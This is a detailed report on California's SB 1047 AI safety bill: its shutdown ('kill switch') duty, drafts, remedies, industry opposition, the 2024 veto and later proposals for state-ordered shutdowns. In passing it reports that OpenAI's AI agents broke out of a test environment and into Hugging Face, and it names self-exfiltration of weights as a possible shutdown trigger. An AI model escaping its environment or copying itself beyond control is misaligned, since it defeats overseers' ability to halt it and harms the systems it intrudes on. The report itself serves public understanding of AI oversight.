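# California's SB 1047: the AI shutdown requirement, its enforcement, and the 2024 veto

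## What SB 1047 was, and the different ways a law can stop an AI model

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it with the backing of three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill would have made developers of very expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks costing $500 million or more. Before training a model, they would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Both houses of California's Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two years later, Newsom proposed that state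 officials should be able to order a shutdown themselves.

### Training, compute and weights

These models are the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How a model responds to a question depends on its weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor, defined weights as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs turn into outputs. During training, a computer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run it.

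Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. It defined a "computing cluster" as a linked set of machines capable in theory of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is also a crude measure of danger, and Newsom made that complaint central to his veto.

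Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, usually far less than was used in the original training. It might be used to make a general model draft contracts, or to remove the model's refusals. Under the bill, most fine-tuning would have produced only a version of the original model. But a fine-tune of a covered model that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million would have counted as a new covered model, and whoever did it would have become a developer with duties of their own.

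Some developers keep a model's weights secret and give customers access only through their own servers. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own servers by turning off access, but it can't shut down copies of a published model that run on other people's computers. The final bill dealt with this by defining full shutdown to cover only the models and copies that the developer controlled.

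### Four things that people call a kill switch

The phrase "kill switch" has been attached to SB 1047 since the bill's first months, but people have used it for different arrangements. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, it meant something companies would have to build into their own operations. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) defined it as the ability to halt a system that has malfunctioned or gone off the rails, without specifying who would have that ability. By November 2026 reporters were using it for a state power, as in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, where it meant an emergency shutdown that officials could order when a company refused to act. A person can consistently support one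 of these and oppose another, so it helps to distinguish them.

A law can require a developer to be able to shut down its AI model. SB 1047 would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. Having that capability takes both engineering and organisation, because the developer has to know where every copy is running, give someone the authority to shut them all down at any hour, and have a method that works. A duty of this kind does not govern whether the developer ever uses the capability.

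*The developer's own conditions for stopping.* SB 1047 would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. A developer might have written, for example, that it would shut a model down if the model copied its own weights to an outside server. The bill did not list such conditions. The developer would have drafted them and been the first to judge whether they had arisen, though the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and compared it with what the developer did.

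A judge can order a company to stop doing something after somebody brings a case against it. The order is called an injunction, and a company that defies one is in contempt of court. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an episode in July in which its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleged unfair competition and a public nuisance, and asked the court to stop the company from continuing certain practices. The state did not ask the judge to turn off a named model, but such an order would also require a complaint, evidence, a reply from the company and a ruling. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

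A law can let an official order a company to stop an AI model at once, with any court challenge coming afterwards. County health officers in California can already close a restaurant's kitchen on the spot when they find an imminent hazard, but no Californian official can do the same to an AI model. The recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would create that power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, describes an order that takes effect immediately while a court reviews it, with the developer free to seek a temporary injunction against the state.

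The state must persuade a judge before the judge orders a model stopped, whereas an official can order it stopped first and justify the decision afterward. Waiting for a judge could be fatal if a model is spreading across outside servers, but an official's immediate order could do great harm if it is mistaken and hospitals or banks depend on the model. From here on, this report calls both kinds of order shutdown orders and the legal authority behind them a halt power.

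Neither kind is much use unless the company can comply. The November 2026 proposals, as printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would therefore require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The final version of SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models and to put in writing the conditions for doing so. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but no official could order a shutdown themselves.

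### Who could halt a model in early 2024

When Wiener introduced the bill, no statute in the United States gave an AI regulator the power to stop a developer from training, running or releasing a model. California had little relevant law of its own. The "existing law" section of the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which describes the rules a bill would change or add to, listed the state's Department of Technology, the duties of its director, and the general principle that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

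The federal government had a little more in place, but nothing that could force a developer to stop a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, on which Wiener said he had drawn heavily, required developers above the same threshold of 10^26 operations to report to the government, but it set up no procedure for stopping them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could test a company's model only if the company agreed. SB 1047 would have required developers to "consider" guidance from the institute and other standard-setting bodies.

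General law still applied to AI companies. The unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws that Bonta invoked in 2026 are much older than the bill, so an Attorney General could in principle have asked a court in early 2024 to restrain a dangerous developer. But he would have had to fit the danger into categories that legislators made for other purposes, without the documents and incident reports that SB 1047 would have given his office.

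On 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to say what it would do if a model reached them, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risks below the thresholds.

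Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field and a supporter of SB 1047, welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models. Under the distinction above, though, these commitments fall entirely into the category of conditions that developers set for themselves. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its models have crossed them. The companies may change their approach later if they explain why in public. They do not commit to maintaining the technical means of shutting down a model already in use, and no outside body can enforce any of the commitments.

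### How a California bill becomes law, and what the Attorney General does with it

California's Legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. When a member introduces a bill, committees in that member's house examine it first and often require changes before it can advance. SB 1047 had its Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2024. If the full house then passes the bill in a floor vote, it goes through the same process in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again on the new version, as happened with SB 1047. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amended text 30–9 a day later. The Senate's second vote was closer than its first and followed a summer of public argument.

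The governor then has a limited time to sign the bill or veto it, and if he does neither, it becomes law without his signature. *Bill Texts* (2024), a record of the bill's versions from the tracking service LegiScan, shows that the Legislature presented SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September 2024. He used nearly all the time he had before vetoing it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had originally passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold but was six short in the Assembly, and California legislators have not overridden a governor in more than four decades. The deadline for an override passed on 30 November 2024.

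The hurry at the end of 2026 arose because the Legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill still pending when a session ends dies. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said that nothing carried over from the session that closed on 30 November 2026. A governor can call a special session on a particular subject, but Newsom was due to leave office on 4 January, and Micheli thought lawmakers were unlikely to meet for one in December.

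If SB 1047 had become law, its main enforcer would have been the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, whom voters elect separately from the governor. The bill allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action, which is an ordinary lawsuit rather than a criminal prosecution. In a civil action, the state must prove its claims, and the judge can award money, issue an injunction, or both. Courts can also grant temporary orders before trial when waiting would do serious harm. Bonta's case against OpenAI, which Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) places in San Francisco Superior Court, is a civil action of this type under the older laws.

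### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: The Senate passes the bill, and the Seoul commitments appear on the same day.
- August 2024: Wiener accepts amendments that remove a proposed state oversight office, the Frontier Model Division. Both houses pass the amended bill on 28 and 29 August.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it. The last step in the legislative history that FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives is a veto awaiting consideration in the Senate.
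- 17 June 2025: Newsom releases a report on frontier AI by experts he convened after the veto, which his office announced in the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Committee staff in the California State Assembly had described it as much narrower than SB 1047.
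- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.
- 18 September 2026: Newsom orders a study of a mandatory kill switch. The order does not impose one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted.
- 16–18 November 2026: Bonta sues OpenAI. Two days later Newsom publishes the recommendations that include a shutdown order by state officials.
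- 23 November 2026: Newsom says that his administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.
- 2 December 2026: Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that he plans an executive order so that agencies can prepare for new AI safety rules. The new Legislature is due to convene on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to take office on 4 January.

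## The drafts of February to July 2024: a shutdown duty and a Frontier Model Division

Wiener's first draft ran to nineteen pages and contained most of the provisions that were later disputed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as he introduced it on 7 February, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability before training a covered model, created a state office to receive their paperwork, and let a court order a model shut down or erased. Senators amended the text five times before passing it in May. The Assembly amended it again on 5 June, and two weeks later an Assembly committee rewrote large parts of it. Those changes entered the bill in July. By then a developer could no longer avoid the shutdown duty by testing its model, but the duty covered far fewer copies of a model.

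### A duty that lapsed once the developer had ruled out danger

The February text did not impose the shutdown duty on every covered model for good. The duty depended on a "positive safety determination", which was the developer's own conclusion that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was a capacity to help cause one of the harms on the bill's list:

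- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- anything comparably severe.

The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

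Before training, the developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model. There was no model to test yet, so it could do this if the planned model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a covered model that had already passed. It then certified its reasoning to the state under penalty of perjury and was free of most of the bill's requirements. A developer that could not make the determination had to put safeguards in place before training began, including protection against theft of the weights, a safety and security protocol, and the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". After training, it tested the model and repeated the determination. If the model passed, the safeguards, including the shutdown capability, were no longer compulsory.

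The duty was therefore a precaution for the period before anyone knew what a model could do. The developer ran the tests, judged the results and signed the certificate without needing an official's agreement, so any check came later. A determination was unreasonable and did not protect the developer if it ignored a risk that another developer, the U.S. AI Safety Institute or the new Frontier Model Division had identified by the time of release.

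A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model without training it and, the coalition said, could not train it without first declaring it safe. Staff correctly replied in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written for the 2 April hearing, that the bill asked a developer only to determine whether it could declare a model safe, and that a developer that could not was free to train it with the safeguards in place. But staff also expected that most developers would be unable to declare their models safe before training, so in practice nearly every covered model would have started out under the shutdown duty.

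The version before that committee also excused honest mistakes. A developer that had wrongly cleared its model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until the safeguards were in place. This was the only passage in these drafts that required a developer to stop a model already running, and it did so only as a condition of being excused. Other clauses required developers to "refrain" from training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Assembly staff later consulted a dictionary and concluded that "refrain" arguably meant only that a developer had to try, so their committee changed the clause on release to a plain prohibition.

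On 16 April the Senate renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional by changing "shall" to "may" in the provision on whether a developer considers if a model qualifies. A cautious company could therefore skip the question and accept the duties. The amendments of 5 June lowered the standard of proof, requiring a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, which did not mean full or practical certainty. They also added the $100 million cost threshold and removed a clause that had covered models with similar performance but less compute.

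The exemption lasted less than two more weeks in that form. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, staff quoted with approval the Chamber's complaint that the exemption was an unusable catch-22, and proposed abolishing it. They also argued that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them. From then on the bill had the same duties but no exemption, and every covered model needed a shutdown capability before training, whatever its test results.

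### How much a full shutdown had to stop

The February text defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A derivative model was any copy, modified or not, or the model combined with other software. A person was any individual, company or other body outside government. Wiener may have meant "a person" to refer only to the developer, but the literal wording required a developer to be able to stop every copy that anybody held. A company could not do this after publishing its weights, so the literal reading amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of a covered model that had not been cleared as safe.

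The 8 April and 16 April versions of the bill kept this definition. It was still in place when the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, since the 5 June amendments show it being replaced. Senators therefore voted for the widest form of the shutdown duty. Their Judiciary Committee's analysis described a "kill switch" that worked on all computers and storage devices, but did not point out what this would mean for open-weight models.

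The bill text of 5 June limited the definition to machines that the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster held or controlled. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, meaning a standard open licence that anyone accepts by downloading the model. The Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and still too narrow.

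The committee's amendments of 18 June replaced all this with three short items: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy now counted as a derivative, so the duty did not extend to a copy that a stranger had downloaded. The committee's staff, rather than Wiener, explained the change. They called the requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and said the new wording was meant to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of into the model itself, and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. They wrote that people who downloaded open models could be sure of not getting "an immutable kill switch" with them.

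The narrower definition had a drawback that staff did not discuss. The bill required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights as a safety incident within 72 hours. But a stolen copy running on a thief's computers is not under the developer's control, so the shutdown capability would not have had to reach it. The February wording did cover stolen copies, although no developer could have shut them down.

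The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on anyone operating a computing cluster. From the first draft, operators had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The drafts did not specify who would decide that an emergency existed. In June the committee changed the shutdown duty to cover the computing resources that a customer was using to train a covered model, so a cloud provider could cut off a training run without the developer's help.

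The June amendments also addressed who was responsible for a modified model. Under the 5 June text, fine-tuning that used more than a quarter of the original training compute produced a new model, for which the original developer was not responsible. The committee replaced that threshold with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, and its staff then doubted whether the figure was workable. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), though the leaked specifications may be unreliable. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A customer could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of its original training, and the original developer would remain responsible. The committee nevertheless kept the figure until 2027 and gave the new state office the power to change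 it after that.

### The Frontier Model Division

The February draft placed that office, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology, which until then had mainly overseen the state government's own computer projects. Developers had to send the Division their certificates that a model was safe, incident reports, a copy of each safety and security protocol, and any change to a protocol within ten business days. A developer whose model had not been cleared also had to send a yearly certificate of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. This certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient. The Division would publish summaries of the certificates and anonymised versions of the incident reports.

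The Division could "advise the Attorney General on potential violations", but the drafts gave it no power to order a developer to stop a model, or to inspect or fine one. Its real influence lay in the guidance, standards and best practices it was to issue, including "more specific requirements" on the duties that the bill imposed. Developers who had not cleared their models had to "implement all covered guidance", which included whatever the Division issued. The Division's guidance would thus have bound them almost as a regulation does, but the section creating the Division set out no procedure for public comment before the guidance took effect. In April the Senate narrowed covered guidance to guidance relevant to managing the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. The June amendments deleted the definition of covered guidance and gave the Division a more formal power to change the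 compute thresholds for covered models by regulation from 2027. Those regulations had to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and they could not alter the $100 million cost threshold.

One of the Division's tasks was to describe the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency, and the "responsive actions that could be ordered by the Governor" once he had proclaimed one. It would also appoint a committee to advise him on when to do so. None of this guidance would limit the governor's authority. Wiener's bill therefore assumed that a governor could already order some response to an AI emergency under existing law. It left the Division to work out what that response might be, and did not specify whether it could include shutting down a private company's model.

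Developers were to pay for the Division through fees, including one for each certificate they filed, and the fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of running it. The fees would go into a special fund, which the Division could spend only when the Legislature appropriated the money, so the Legislature could have withheld the Division's funding without repealing the law.

Some supporters thought the Division too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted either a Division with the power to audit developers or compulsory audits by accredited outsiders, so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework". Senate Judiciary Committee staff were sympathetic and suggested that Wiener strengthen both the Division and the Attorney General. The first drafts had let developers choose whether to use accredited auditors, but the Assembly committee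 made audits mandatory from 1 January 2028.

Because the Division would accredit auditors and set thresholds, it would influence both which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave this influence as its reason for adding oversight of the Division. Its amendments moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, which also contains the Department of Technology, and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one member each. The governor could also name an executive director. This arrangement gave neither the Board nor the Division any power to stop a model, and it lasted only until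 the August amendments, which removed the Division and enlarged the Board.

### What a court could order

The February text required the Attorney General to sue ("shall commence a civil action") if he had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. On 16 April the Senate changed "shall" to "may" and required him to find a violation first. People harmed by a model could receive damages in his case, and the April amendments added punitive damages. The drafters also seem to have expected injured people to bring their own suits under ordinary law, because the February text required the Division to propose jury instructions for such cases. In April the Senate limited those instructions to cases about the duties in the bill itself.

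Under the February draft, a judge could grant an injunction or another preventive order, "including deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". The draft also listed "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" among the other relief available. A company could restart a model after a shutdown if the court later lifted the order, but deletion would have destroyed the product of at least $100 million of computing, going by the threshold the bill later adopted.

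A court could grant an injunction or order deletion only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A separate paragraph allowed shutdown orders, along with other relief the court considered appropriate, without that condition. Staff in both houses told legislators that the condition applied to all these orders, including shutdowns, which made the bill seem more restrained than it was. Under the bill's text, the Attorney General could have asked for a shutdown over a missing safety protocol, though a judge could have refused.

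The amended text of 5 June suggests that the drafters understood this. It spelled out the harms that justified an injunction or deletion, such as death, bodily injury and damage to property. For violations before 1 January 2026, a court could not order deletion, impose a civil penalty, or order the shutdown of a model "that does not present an imminent threat to public safety". The restriction on shutdowns would have been pointless if the general rule had already required a threat. A judge could still shut down an imminently dangerous model in the first year.

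Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The June text based them on the market price of the training compute instead, so for a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also hold affiliated companies liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

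Under the February draft, a developer could be prosecuted for perjury if it falsely claimed, before training, that its model was safe. The April amendments extended this to the certificate filed after testing and to the yearly certificate of compliance, which a senior officer had to sign personally. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an executive who made an honest misjudgement would not have committed it.

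The bill summary prepared for the June hearing still listed both deletion and shutdown among the remedies. The committee left both unchanged because Wiener had promised to restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was to hear the bill next.

### The arguments before the committees

About forty organisations supported the bill at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing in April, including AI safety groups, small technology companies and a regional council of the ironworkers' union. Nine opposed it, almost all of them trade associations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not appear on either list under their own names.

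Supporters argued chiefly that the danger was real and the burden small. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, called the bill a "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Staff observed that seven leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and secure their weights, so the bill would require much of what they had already agreed to do. That argument works for testing and security but is weaker for the shutdown capability, which was not among the promises staff listed.

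The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce replied that size was a poor measure of danger, since a small malicious model could do more harm than a large responsible one, and that any threshold would be obsolete within a year. It wanted the state to wait for the U.S. AI Safety Institute and warned of inconsistent state laws. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the bill as "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Staff answered that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that the companies' leaders took the risk seriously, which makes it hard for the industry's lobbyists to call it imaginary, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is.

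The staff themselves found it unclear who would decide which benchmarks counted, and they called the bill's repeated appeals to reasonableness "arguably overly vague". The opponents they quoted concentrated on the certificates and definitions, which would have affected every covered developer whether or not anything went wrong. None of the quoted objections concerned a judge's power to order a model shut down or deleted.

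By June the argument had moved to the shutdown duty and its effect on open models. Staff of the Assembly committee defended the amended bill as the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and pointed out that the most advanced models of the day had used only about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under it. They also denied that it created a state licensing system, which was strictly correct because no official would approve models. But from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division to use or release a covered model, and the auditor could have kept a model off the market by refusing one.

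## Industry opposition and the August 2024 amendments

The largest AI companies did not register as supporters or opponents for the April hearing, and trade associations represented the industry. Over the summer, the companies wrote to state officials themselves, as did investors, researchers and open-source groups. Wiener replied to several of them by letter. On 15 August he accepted amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division and much of the state's power to punish developers before anyone was harmed. The amendments kept the requirement to build a shutdown capability, which few opponents had made their main complaint.

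### Who wrote against the bill

In June, Meta vice president Rob Sherman sent Wiener five pages of "significant concerns". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use for safety tests. Google predicted in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech".

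Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with over $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, published the most detailed legal criticism of the bill. Its chief legal officer was replying to a public letter in which Wiener had accused the firm and Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" (Fortune, 2024).

AI researchers were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, favored rules against particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography, over rules for models in general. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist.

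Academics and students at several University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill, which CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, publicised. They objected to its "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" and doubted that anyone could forecast AI risk or measure dangerous capabilities scientifically. Wiener answered similar criticism on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee. He set aside "Terminator" scenarios and pointed to biological weapons and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks, which developers had named as risks. He argued more convincingly that these dangers were worth testing for than that anyone knew how to test for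 them. He cited the Seoul commitments and a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as evidence that standards were emerging, but the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds.

### Open-weight models and the shutdown duty

Open-source advocates feared through the summer that the bill would punish developers for publishing models, because a developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The June rewrite of the shutdown duty did not resolve their concerns. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but wanted the bill improved "so that it does not harm the open-source community". Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website on which developers share models. Lofgren also criticised the "kill switch",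 a label Wiener thought mistaken.

Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers argued that the shutdown requirement applied to "all covered models, whether in the control of the developer or not", and that the duty depended on the developer's control only for modified versions and copies. Wiener, however, told Lofgren that once a model had left the developer's possession, for example through open-sourcing, the developer was "no longer responsible for being able to shut down the model".

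Andreessen Horowitz had read the grammar of the June text correctly. As staff of the California State Assembly summarised it, the words "controlled by a developer" followed "all covered model derivatives" and did not limit "a covered model". But because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, the shutdown duty still did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. The unqualified words "a covered model" could cover little beyond the original, which a developer would normally keep. The August text removed the doubt. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists control as a condition for both models and derivatives, and states that copies in other people's hands carried no shutdown requirement. Wiener's word "possession" was slightly inaccurate, since a developer may control a model that runs on a cloud company's machines.

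The firm made two further arguments about shutdown. The first was that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This is weak because the thresholds were amounts of compute and money, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has a budget for it. The second was that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit a backdoor in encryption. SB 1047 did not put a hidden off-switch in the weights or give an outsider the key, either of which would have made this a serious objection. The sponsors noted that the bill did not prescribe how to perform a shutdown, so a developer could have complied with a reliable procedure for turning off its own servers. Any such procedure needs protection from intruders, but an intruder with that much access could do worse things than switch a model off.

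The bill would have affected Meta mainly through duties other than the shutdown requirement. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* used Meta's Llama models as the test case. The largest of them had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, under half the threshold, but the next generation could easily cross it. Meta would then have needed the ability to shut down the copies it controlled, which is not hard. It would also have needed a safety and security protocol with tests that accounted for the possibility of someone modifying the model to make it more dangerous. This is a much heavier demand on a company that publishes its weights. The open-weight objection was therefore mainly about responsibility for what other people do with a published model.

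Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. But three of the top six models on a ranking he helped devise were already Chinese, so even if Chinese models had taken the lead, that would not have shown that SB 1047 was the cause.

### Liability and the decision to release

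Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible for every later use. Andreessen Horowitz argued more broadly that the bill created civil liability "well beyond existing tort law", the body of law on compensation for injuries. The firm said that software companies usually govern their customers' use by contract, and that California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss where a contract exists.

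Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, found the industry's fear revealing. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup, adding that the companies faced standards that nearly all other products already met. In their summary, the sponsors argued that everyone already has a legal duty to take reasonable care, and that a developer that does not can be sued for foreseeable harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own acts had not caused or materially enabled.

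The sponsors had the stronger argument on compensation for victims. The rule about contracts concerns financial losses between a company and its customers, so it would not protect a developer from lawsuits by the families of people killed by a weapon that its model had helped a stranger build. Andreessen Horowitz was right about penalties. Penalties set as a share of a model's training compute cost, and available whether or not anyone had been harmed, were new to software regulation.

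The firm also warned that startups relying on a covered model might suddenly lose it "if the AG orders the developer to shut down a model". Only a judge could have given that order, but customers who had done nothing wrong would still have lost the service, and none of the letters addressed how a court should weigh that loss.

Several of the firm's claims about who would be liable misread the bill's definitions. Its lawyers wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. In the June text, however, a "developer" was someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute to produce a new covered model, so a small company adapting Llama would not have been one. The lawyers also pointed out that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but those models had reached that figure in their original training, for which the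 threshold was 10^26. The lower figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. They also observed that many startups had raised more than $100 million, which is different from spending that much on the compute for one model.

The most alarming objection concerned criminal liability. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this, since the crime was perjury and required a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" but made a better point. It argued that an executive would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure, and that cautious lawyers would advise listing every danger they could think of. The state would then receive long certificates with little useful information. The firm added that something similar had happened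 with other disclosure rules, and cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain length.

### The new state agency

Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill, thought the Frontier Model Division was unaccountable. The Division could change the compute thresholds starting in 2027, and the firm saw "far too much unchecked discretion" in this power and no guarantee that startups would stay below the thresholds. It also distrusted the committee that would advise the Division on open-source AI. The committee's guidelines would not be binding, but a court might treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

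The firm overstated the first danger, because the June text limited any new definition and the Division could not change the $100 million floor. Its point about guidelines was sounder, because courts consider official guidance when they decide what counts as reasonable.

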